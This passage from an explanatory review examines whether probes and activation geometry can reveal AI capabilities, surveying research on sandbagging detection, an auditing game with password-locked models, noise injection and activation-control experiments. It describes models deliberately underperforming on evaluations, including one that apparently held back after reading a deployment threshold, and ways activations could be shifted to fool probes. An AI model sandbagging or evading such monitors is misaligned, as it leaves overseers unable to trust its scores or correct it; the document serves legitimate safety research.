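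An overall score can also hide weaknesses. Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, looked for them with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few items from a list of thousands of features. Another language model usually gives each feature a label, such as "coding syntax". If *s*ᵢ is the average strength of a feature in question *i*, and *m*ᵢ is the model's grade on that question, the model's score for the feature is

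Σ *m*ᵢ*s*ᵢ / Σ *s*ᵢ.

For example, if a feature has strengths of 0.8, 0.2 and 0 in three questions, and the model gets only the first and third right, the model's score for that feature is 0.8. The third question does not count because the feature is absent from it.

The method recovered known weaknesses in five open models, such as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. It also revealed gaps in the benchmarks. In ten benchmarks analyzed with Llama-3.1-8B's features, English football was among the best-covered topics, while 314 features were absent or nearly absent, including some about law and about how an assistant should discuss its own instructions.

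A low score for a feature suggests that the model may lack a skill, but doesn't prove it. Questions about contracts, for example, might be hard because they are unusually long. Bohacek and colleagues show that the method works even with features from a different model, so the features mainly sort the questions by content. The evidence about the tested model's ability comes from its grades.

### What a probe can learn by itself

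A probe may succeed because it has learned to do the task itself. The activation for "17 × 24" has to contain both numbers in some form. With enough examples, a large enough probe could learn to multiply them and output 408, even if the model cannot.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check whether a probe is memorizing its task. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to identify each word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Because the tags were random, a probe could learn them only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

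| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes were about equally accurate on the real task, but the large nonlinear one could memorize almost anything, so we can infer much less about ELMo from its accuracy. Judging layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 versus 96.6 percent), but more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0).

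*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks for not resembling language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so memorizing words is the best strategy. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly the labels can be encoded using the activations. If two probes are equally accurate, the one that needs more examples or a more complicated rule gets a worse result.

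Researchers can design control probes to test for whatever shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether activations from a model's written reasoning would lead to the right answer when inserted into another run. Earlier activations worked more often, so a probe could do well by recognizing position alone. The control probes therefore learned from labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

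The most obvious shortcut for a probe that predicts correctness is to detect how difficult the question is. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) used categories of questions that the models answered correctly 62, 33 and 20 percent of the time. Over all questions, probes were only 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best predictor based on the prompt, a difference within the noise. As a possible explanation, the paper suggests that a model's activations must reflect its decision whether to refuse a question, but need not reflect whether its answer is correct, because that also depends on facts outside the model.

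*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) avoids the shortcut by comparing right and wrong answers to the same question. Across different questions, activations from early in the reasoning added little to what question difficulty already predicted, but they could still distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. This is good evidence that the activations contain information about correctness. That information would help a developer choose between two answers more than it would help an evaluator estimate a score, because question difficulty already predicts much of the score.

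### Information the model may not use

Even if a probe has not learned the task itself, the model may never use the information the probe reads. Later layers might not process it, or the model might be unable to combine it with whatever else the task requires. A probe's success is therefore weak evidence of capability until researchers find a way to make the model act on the information.

Researchers can test whether a model uses the information a probe finds by changing the activation along the probe's direction and checking whether the answer changes. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* uses a similar step, called grafting, after probing to test whether exposing the information improves the model's answers. If neither intervention nor further training improves the answers, the model does not have the capability in any useful sense, however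 accurate the probe is.

### How much repeats the model's confidence

A model's output probabilities give some indication of whether its answer is right. An answer with a probability of 0.98 is more likely to be correct than one with a probability of 0.4. Probes may largely recover this confidence, which evaluators can get more easily from the outputs.

*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) measured how much activations add to a baseline that combined the question, the answer, the output probabilities and the consistency of repeated answers. It used two cybersecurity tasks. In one, the model had to recall the catalog number of an attack technique or software weakness, and an answer counted as wrong if it contained a nonexistent number. The other was multiple choice. The table shows the AUROC for detecting errors.

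| Model and task | Baseline | Activations alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, catalog numbers | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, catalog numbers | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 |

On catalog numbers, the activations perform well on their own but add almost nothing to the baseline, because the number itself is usually enough to tell whether it is invented. They add more on multiple-choice questions, but part of Llama's gain came from a weak baseline. When Li and colleagues added Llama's full written response to the baseline, the gain fell from 0.060 to 0.039.

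Results for code are similar. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), a probe on DiffuCoder had an AUROC of 0.842, barely better than the 0.838 obtained from the uncertainty of the model's output probabilities. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the probe (0.677) did worse than the probability the model gave its generated code (0.703). Activations can therefore contain information about correctness that output probabilities lack, but it is hard to tell how much from a high AUROC alone.

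### What remains after removing confidence

Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, tried to isolate the part of a probe's signal that the model's outputs do not reveal. Carmichael used linear probes on activations from the middle of a model to predict its loss on each word piece, then calculated the partial rank correlation between the predictions and the actual loss, controlling for the model's confidence (the highest probability it gave to any next piece) and the overall size of the activation.

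In the smallest GPT-2 model, controlling for confidence lowered the correlation from 0.51 to 0.29. Also controlling for a small network trained to predict the loss from the last layer's activations lowered it to 0.14. Across 14 models from six families, controlling for confidence reduced the correlation by an average of 60 percent, so these probes mostly measured confidence.

The amount that remained did not depend on model size in any consistent way:

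| Model | Layers | Attention heads per layer | Correlation after removing confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 16 | 0.11 |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 8 | 0.25 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 16 | 0.11 |
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 40 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 32 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 24 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 32 | 0.09 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 32 | 0.31 |

The correlation stayed between 0.21 and 0.28 in Qwen 2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. In the Pythia family, whose models share training data and most of their training method, the signal nearly disappeared only in models with 24 layers and 16 attention heads. A second version of Pythia-1.4B, trained on data without duplicates, gave the same result. Nonlinear probes did not recover the signal.

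Early in training, Pythia-1.4B had a correlation of about 0.3, much like Pythia-1B. It later lost most of this signal but kept getting better at predicting text, and it finished with a lower perplexity than Pythia-1B (18.4 against 20.6). Ranking the two models' capabilities by the strength of their probe signals would therefore put them in the wrong order.

The evidence doesn't fully support the title. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same width and the same number of layers and heads, but their results are very different, so the training method must matter too. No other model in the Pythia family has 24 layers or 16 heads, so Carmichael cannot tell whether either is responsible, or which. The results are also for loss on individual tokens, which might behave differently from correctness on whole questions.

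The probe's practical benefit was small. When the probe and a confidence monitor each flagged 20 percent of GPT-2's word pieces, the probe caught 14.9 percent of all errors that the monitor missed. Random flagging in place of the probe would have caught 13.0 percent. On plausible-sounding falsehoods from TruthfulQA, probes in three larger models performed close to chance.

### Probes learn from graded answers

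A more basic limitation of using probes that predict correctness as an alternative to benchmarks is that the probes are trained on benchmark grades. Any mistakes in the answer key and any score inflation from leaked questions therefore carry over to the probes, and testing them on other questions from the same benchmark will not reveal either problem.

Deliberate underperformance also affects the predictions of a probe trained on a model's graded answers. Suppose a model can solve 80 of 100 questions but intentionally gets 30 of those wrong. It scores 50 percent, and a perfect probe trained on those answers will also predict 50 percent.

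The checkpoint probes, RepCore and the feature scores from sparse autoencoders all depend on graded answers in this way. Truth probes are less affected, because their labels record whether a claim is true, regardless of the model's answer. They still need a correct answer key, and they test whether knowledge is present, not whether a model can carry out a long task such as writing a program. Evaluators could also train a correctness probe on answers the model gave after full elicitation, but they could then grade those answers directly.

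A probe could still be useful if it worked on ungraded questions, but probes often do badly on new material. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on two models' activations to find false claims that both models had accepted. Its AUROC was 0.82 on familiar datasets but at most 0.66 on new ones. A new model also needs a new probe, because the same direction in its activations can mean something different. Before evaluators can use a correctness probe on a new model, they have to test the model and grade its answers.

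## Are internal measures harder to sandbag?

A probe trained on a model's graded answers will be skewed by any deliberate mistakes in them. Effective rank, similarity to other models and brain alignment can be computed without grades, so they might avoid this problem. A sandbagging model can lower its test score just by giving wrong answers, but to lower an internal measure it would have to change a statistic that the evaluator computes from millions of numbers and doesn't have to disclose. If models have too little control over their activations to do this, an internal measure could detect ability that a benchmark misses.

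An internal measure that a model has little control over can still be untrustworthy, because it may change as a side effect of underperformance. Similarly, people can't easily control their pulse, but it may speed up when they lie.

### How much control models have over their activations

Models can change their activations to some extent when prompted to. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 represented a word more strongly when instructed to think about it than when instructed not to. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera et al., 2026) reports similar tests on 25 open-weight models with 4 billion to 744 billion weights. Each model copied a sentence while instructed to think about something unrelated, such as bread. All of them could strengthen the concept in their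 activations, but none could confine the change to a layer named in the prompt. Larger models did not have more control. Llama 3.1 8B had the most, and a few of the newest models had very little.

A model that can control its representation of one concept may still be unable to control the geometry of its activations. If it adds the same vector to a layer's activation for every input, the distances between activations and their covariance stay the same. Effective rank, the participation ratio and CKA therefore do not change, and neither does a brain score, because the regression's constant offsets the shift. But the shift can change a linear probe's prediction. The example probe that gave the activation (3, 2) a 73 percent chance of a correct answer would give it 27 percent after a shift of (−2, 0).

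Geometric measures lose this protection if the model adds the vector to only some inputs. For example, a layer whose covariance has eigenvalues 4, 2, 1 and 1 has a participation ratio of 2.91. If the model adds a vector of length 4 in an unused direction to a random half of the inputs, that direction gets a variance of 4 and the participation ratio rises to 3.79, even though the model's abilities haven't changed. Even a constant shift can alter the geometry of later layers, because they may respond to it differently for each input.

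In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can learn to change a number computed from its own activations. They showed Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models up to 256 sentences, each labeled by where the model's activation for that sentence lay along a chosen direction. The models then had to write a new sentence that would get a given label. They did best when the direction had a clear meaning, such as moral versus immoral, or accounted for a lot of the variance in activations. Ji-An and colleagues concluded that models can monitor and control only a small part of their activation space.

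Even that may overstate it, because a model could succeed by detecting what the labeled sentences have in common, without access to its own activations. Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*. They computed 42 scores from activations and asked models to raise or lower them, showing the current score after every turn. On their scale, 100 points cover nearly the whole range of scores for ordinary sentences.

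When the models wrote their own sentences, Gemma-4-31B moved its scores by 24 points within 20 turns. But its sentences moved other models' scores by similar amounts, so at least part of its success came from learning which sentences score high. Another experiment fixed the sentence so that only the models' internal processing could vary. Three of the ten models moved their scores in the requested direction, by 1.8, 1.1 and 0.4 points after 30 turns. The other seven moved theirs by at most 0.2 points.

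This is reasonably good evidence for limited control in models with 9 to 32 billion weights. The models could also see the score, which they could not do in a real evaluation. However, only 12 of the 42 scores describe geometry, such as how sharply the path of activations turns from word to word, and the results are averages over all 42. Baldelli and colleagues do not rule out that more capable models have more control.

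### Measuring on ordinary text

A model's activations depend only on its weights and its input. If a model underperforms only when it recognizes a test, its activations for an encyclopedia article are therefore exactly the same as they would be if it never underperformed, provided it doesn't mistake the article for part of a test. Every measure computed from those activations is also the same, including similarity to a reference model and brain alignment.

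It also holds only if the weights are the same. Many experiments use password-locked models, which *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) introduced as a simple model of hidden capabilities. These models are trained to imitate a weaker model whenever the password is missing, and this training may also change how they represent ordinary text. In Tülu, for instance, effective rank rose during ordinary fine-tuning.

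The larger problem is that a model's representations of ordinary text reveal little about a particular skill. A model that hides only its ability to break into computers may represent encyclopedia articles almost exactly as a model without that ability would. An evaluator could still predict a test score from the measure and become suspicious if the actual score is much lower. But with a correlation of 0.66, which Herbst and colleagues found between nearest-neighbor overlap and MMLU, the typical error is about 11 points on a test with a standard deviation of 15. A model that deliberately lowered its score by 13 points would hardly stand out, since about one honest model in eight would fall at least that far below its prediction.

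If a model hid 40 points on a broad test, its score would be noticeably lower than its internal geometry predicts. The score would probably also be noticeably lower than the model's loss on the same text predicts, because a model that holds back only in tests leaves both its geometry and its loss unchanged. Geometry therefore offers no special protection against this kind of sandbagging unless it predicts ability better than loss does, and there is little evidence that it can.

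### Measuring on the test itself

Activations for the test questions are more likely to contain information about the skill being tested, but they also contain information about the decision to underperform. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) studies three models with 7 to 8 billion weights that were made to sandbag by prompts or further training. According to the paper, early layers encode the intent to sandbag along a single axis of the activations, and a later layer uses that information when selecting an answer.

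If this is right, the choice of layer matters a lot. Before the layer that uses the axis, sandbagging might shift the activations for all the test questions by a similar amount, which would leave most of the geometry intact. After that layer, the activations would increasingly reflect the wrong answer. An evaluator might therefore do better with a middle layer than with the last one, but the right layer is hard to find without a version of the model that is known not to be sandbagging.

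Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, measured how underperformance changes the relations between attention heads. They gave four models the same 400 MMLU questions under two prompts. One asked for correct answers and the other gave the model an incentive to answer incorrectly. The analysis then had four steps:

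1. Record each head's output at the last word piece before the answer.
2. Measure how strongly the outputs of every two heads vary together across the questions.
3. Link the quarter of pairs with the strongest relations.
4. Sort the heads into communities, which are groups of closely related heads, and count the links inside them.

The table shows the links between an average head and its own community, as a percentage of all the links that head could have.

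| Model | Asked to answer correctly | Asked to underperform |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 7.02 | 5.94 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.15 | 4.74 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.79 | 5.10 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6.44 | 5.93 |

The figure fell in all four models with each of four methods of finding communities, making 16 comparisons. The drops ranged from 0.31 to 1.66 percentage points, while rewording the honest prompt changed the figure by at most 0.24 points. Only four of these comparisons are independent, because the four methods use the same activations from each model. The incentive to fail also gives the model something new to process, which could affect the heads whether or not the model decides to underperform.

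Still, the weights were the same under both prompts, so this internal measure depends on more than what a model can do. It is also hard to interpret for an unfamiliar model. Qwen3-32B had fewer links when it was not sandbagging than Mistral-24B had when it was, so a low value means little without a baseline from the same model when it is not sandbagging.

Dimensionality seems to change as well. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) calculated residual rank, the share of the singular values' total outside the eight largest, for the activations within a single prompt. Nyoma trained GPT-2 models to give wrong answers when a trigger word appeared and correct answers otherwise. In the smaller model, residual rank averaged 0.076 for correct answers and 0.165 for triggered wrong ones. It averaged 0.077 in a separate model that had learned only the wrong answers, so being wrong did not by itself raise it. In three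 newer models, instructions to lie in a role-play raised residual rank by a factor of 1.4 to 2.6.

Some of this increase may come from the prompts. The trigger adds at least one word piece to a short question, and longer prompts leave more directions outside the first eight. Nyoma controlled for length in one of the newer models by padding the honest prompts with a repeated word, and residual rank was still higher for the lies (0.238 against 0.179). But role-play instructions add variety as well as length, and repeating one word adds little variety. The experiments also concern lies about simple facts, and Nyoma did not test whether residual rank predicts a model's full score on a benchmark.

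*The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (2025) comes closer to testing geometry on a sandbagging model. It gives a password-locked model questions modeled on WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, and records the last activation from each layer with and without the password. It then compares the two sets of activations using persistent homology, which describes a cloud of points by features such as clusters and loops. A difference between the two sets could help an evaluator detect the lock. Estimating capability is harder, because the measure would have to stay the same with and without the password and still differ between strong and weak models.

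Direct evidence on the other geometric measures is limited. If a sandbagging model imitates a weak one closely enough, its activations on the test might resemble the weak model's, and its similarity to a strong reference model would then fall along with its score. But if the model works out the right answer before giving a wrong one, its similarity might stay high while its score falls.

Some sandbagging is easy to detect from a model's answers alone. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, Cacioli (2026) told Llama-3-8B to do badly on 2,000 questions with ten options each. The model chose option E 51 percent of the time and kept favoring E after Cacioli rotated the options. Its accuracy was 72 percent when the correct answer was E and 4 percent when it was A. Only one of the three models tested followed the instruction to underperform,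 and a more capable model would probably make more plausible mistakes. But researchers who test an internal detector on models that were simply told to fail should check whether the answers already reveal the sandbagging.

### The auditing game

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a harder trial with FAR.AI and Anthropic. Taylor and colleagues published it in December 2025. A red team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging. A blue team had to identify those two without knowing how the red team had trained the models. The tasks included reasoning, programming, science questions, tic-tac-toe and capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model hacks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

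The blue team had 160 person-hours for the first phase, in which it could read transcripts, try different prompts and apply probes. It then had 80 more person-hours, in which it could also train the models. The table shows how likely the team thought it was that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What the red team had made | After phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger that imitates a much smaller model on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
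| Oak | Sandbagger that underperforms only at capture-the-flag | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest model that overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest model that sometimes switches languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest small model with extra layers that do nothing | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase (Oak) and two in the second (Cedar and Maple). After the first phase, it recommended deploying only Cedar. Taylor and colleagues note that the team's percentages are probably exaggerated, because a sandbagger counted as caught only if the team gave it at least 90 percent.

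Reading transcripts didn't reliably show which models were sandbagging. Cedar's mistakes looked like those of the small model it imitated, so they didn't seem deliberate. Yew really was a small model, but the blue team expected more of it because it appeared larger, and they became suspicious when it repeated commands that had already failed. Changing the prompts didn't help either, because it improved some honest models more than it improved Cedar.

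Probes that the blue team trained to distinguish activations for honest and dishonest statements did better. Their scores were clearly elevated for Cedar across many tasks. In later analysis, the scores fell when Cedar received its password, even after controlling for whether its answers were correct. The blue team's first verdicts would have been somewhat better if it had relied on the probes.

The blue team had reasons to distrust the probes. Double negatives caused false alarms in Baobab and Oak, and Maple's scores looked high only because the blue team had compared them with too small a set of ordinary conversations. The probe for Oak did not work at all, which the blue team discovered by checking whether its scores rose when a prompt told Oak to underperform. In tic-tac-toe, the probes indicated more deception when Cedar played well than when it blundered.

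After the game, the researchers tried other ways of reading activations, which had similar weaknesses. Probes trained specifically on sandbagging were about as useful as the original ones and also missed Oak. Using a sparse autoencoder, they found that a feature related to incorrect information was more active in Cedar during tests. But in the unmodified Llama model from which Cedar was made, the most active feature during tests was about refusing unethical requests, and an investigator could easily have mistaken that feature for a sign of sandbagging.

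None of these methods estimated how capable Cedar was. With a perfect sandbagging detector, an evaluator would know to distrust the score but not what it should have been.

### Why restoring performance is easier than detecting sandbagging

In the second phase, the blue team fine-tuned every model except Yew, which it had no time for. It trained each model on a single correct solution to a task, written by a stronger model, then retested it. This restored the full performance of both sandbaggers wherever the researchers tried it. Cedar improved most on the tasks where it had sandbagged most. Oak improved by about 35 percentage points at capture-the-flag, but the researchers tested this only after the game because the blue team had run out of time to train models on that task.

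Honest models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions, which kept the blue team suspicious of it. Suppose two models score 50 percent before such training and 60 percent after it. An evaluator measuring what they can do can record 60 percent for both without explaining the improvement. But the evaluator still knows almost nothing about which one was sandbagging, because the improvement could reflect deliberate underperformance in one and an unfamiliar answer format in the other.

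Training can also raise a score by more than the model was hiding. Giving Oak its password raised its capture-the-flag score by only 13 points, so most of the 35-point gain from training was ordinary improvement. That is not a problem if the extra points reflect what the model can do with proper elicitation. In tic-tac-toe, however, most models scored nearly 100 percent after being shown one winning game, because the opponent always played the same moves and the model could repeat the demonstration.

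The demonstration has to match the task. Although training Cedar on a science question raised its capture-the-flag score by 17 points, training Oak on other tasks hardly changed its capture-the-flag score. A model that hides one narrow skill may therefore keep hiding it unless the evaluator already suspects this and has a correct solution to show the model. For open-ended work such as research, nobody may be able to write a correct solution.

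Taylor and colleagues describe several other limits. Models that underperform in pursuit of a goal may be harder to restore than password-locked ones, because they might behave well during training and hold back again later. The two sandbaggers had learned when to fail without needing to reason about it, so models that do reason about it might be easier to catch. Both came from the same Llama model, and there was only one blue team, so the game can't provide reliable error rates. The rules also barred the red team from training its models against internal detectors, and such training generally weakens the detectors.

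### Noise injection and later methods

An older method, from *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024), tries to disrupt sandbagging by adding random numbers to a model's weights. It doesn't require any correct solutions. The noise should make an honest model worse, but in a sandbagging model it may disrupt the underperformance before it damages the underlying skill, which would raise accuracy.

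Tice and colleagues tried 100 noise strengths with five random patterns each, then divided the best accuracy by the original accuracy. The table shows some of these improvement ratios.

| Model and test | Full effort | Underperforming |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, hazardous knowledge (WMDP) | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Llama-3-8B, exam questions (MMLU) | 1.06 | 1.45 |
| Phi-3-medium, school science | 1.03 | 10.29 |
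| Password-locked Mistral-7B, hazardous knowledge (WMDP) | 1.01 | 3.12 |
| Mistral Large, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 1.08 | 1.52 |

The ratio was higher for the underperforming model in every pair. Part of the difference comes from how the ratio is calculated, since a model that scores 90 percent can't have a ratio above 1.11, while one that scores 9 percent can reach 11. Taking the best of 500 results also favors scores that are high by chance.

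Mistral Large is the most interesting case because nobody had told it to fail. After reading a note that a model that did too well at arithmetic would not be deployed, it solved 20 of 30 problems. Two noisy versions solved all 30. If noise had only changed at random which problems it solved, the best score in 500 attempts would typically have been about 27, and only about one in 400 searches of that size would have produced a perfect score. Luck could explain much of the improvement, but probably not two perfect scores.

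Later results are less encouraging. Taylor and colleagues tested noise injection on Cedar and Oak after the auditing game. The average ratio was 1.09 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.04 on tasks where they performed well. Both were far below the ratio of about 2 that they usually saw in models instructed to underperform. The difference between the two averages was statistically significant, but it was so small and inconsistent that an evaluator testing one unfamiliar model could hardly act on it.

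Niyigaba and colleagues compared a method based on their head networks with a noise baseline. They found the heads that lost the most links under sandbagging and switched them off just before the answer. This recovered more accuracy than switching off random heads and lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points when the models weren't sandbagging. In a stronger version, they trained small adjustments to the same heads on correct demonstrations. The table shows MMLU accuracy, in percent, for models prompted to underperform.

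| Model | No intervention | Noise | Light fine-tuning | Adjusted heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24.3 | 33.0 | 64.9 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3 | 56.5 | 57.1 | 70.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.3 | 45.9 | 60.1 | 63.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.5 | 40.7 | 74.5 | 76.8 |

Noise helped three of the four models but recovered less performance than the methods that learn from correct answers. Adjusting the heads gave the best results, with less variation between runs than fine-tuning. Information about internal structure helped here by showing the researchers where to intervene.

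The advantage was less clear in two password-locked Mistral models. Adjusting the heads brought both to about 52 percent, while noise left them near 16 percent. But putting five solved examples in the prompt gave 58 and 51 percent without any internal access. Full fine-tuning reached only 28 and 18 percent, which seems to conflict with its success in the auditing game. The demonstrations may explain the difference, since Niyigaba and colleagues say they took theirs from MMLU, while Taylor and colleagues used a solution to the same task they were testing.

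*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) also intervenes on activations. Its method matched fine-tuning at recovering hidden performance in eleven password-locked models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion weights. On models other researchers had released, it recovered 99 and 94 percent of that performance in two versions of Mistral-7B, but only 44 percent in Gemma-2-9B.

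All these interventions still rely on a benchmark. The evaluator changes the model, asks the questions again and grades the answers. This can make the score more accurate if the model is sandbagging.

### Access to activations in 2026

What an evaluator can do about sandbagging depends on how much of the model the developer opens up.

| Access | Possible checks |
|---|---|
| Answers only | Read transcripts, reorder options, put solved examples in the prompt |
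| Activations | Measure geometry, apply probes |
| Permission to alter a running model | Add noise, switch off heads, change activations |
| Permission to train | Fine-tune on correct demonstrations |

With an open-weight model, anyone with enough computing power can do all of this. With a closed model, an outside evaluator needs the developer's cooperation for everything below the first row. Noise injection requires relatively little cooperation, because Tice and colleagues designed it for evaluators who are allowed to alter the weights but not to see their values. They also built a version for Inspect, AISI's software for running evaluations. AISI has since released vLLM-Lens, a tool for recording activations, which Baldelli and colleagues used on their open-weight models.

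Developers have full access to their own models and already use it. According to Kowalski and colleagues, leading companies, including OpenAI, run probes on activations as safeguards in their products. Companies also probe and alter activations to study and suppress evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Kowalski and colleagues cite Anthropic's work on this.

Suppressing evaluation awareness is the use of internal representations most relevant to capability assessments. If a model underperforms only when it recognizes a test, weakening that recognition should bring its score closer to its real ability. The evaluator still estimates ability from graded answers, and the result depends on whether the intervention removed the recognition without damaging the skill. Neither this method nor the use of probes as safeguards estimates capability from the dimensionality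 or similarity of representations.

Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers testing for dangerous capabilities look into fine-tuning models on correct demonstrations of the task before recording a score. Kowalski and colleagues recommend that developers and evaluators keep measuring how well new models can control their activations. They followed the training of two Olmo models and found that this control rose during the initial training on text, although no stage of training explicitly taught it.
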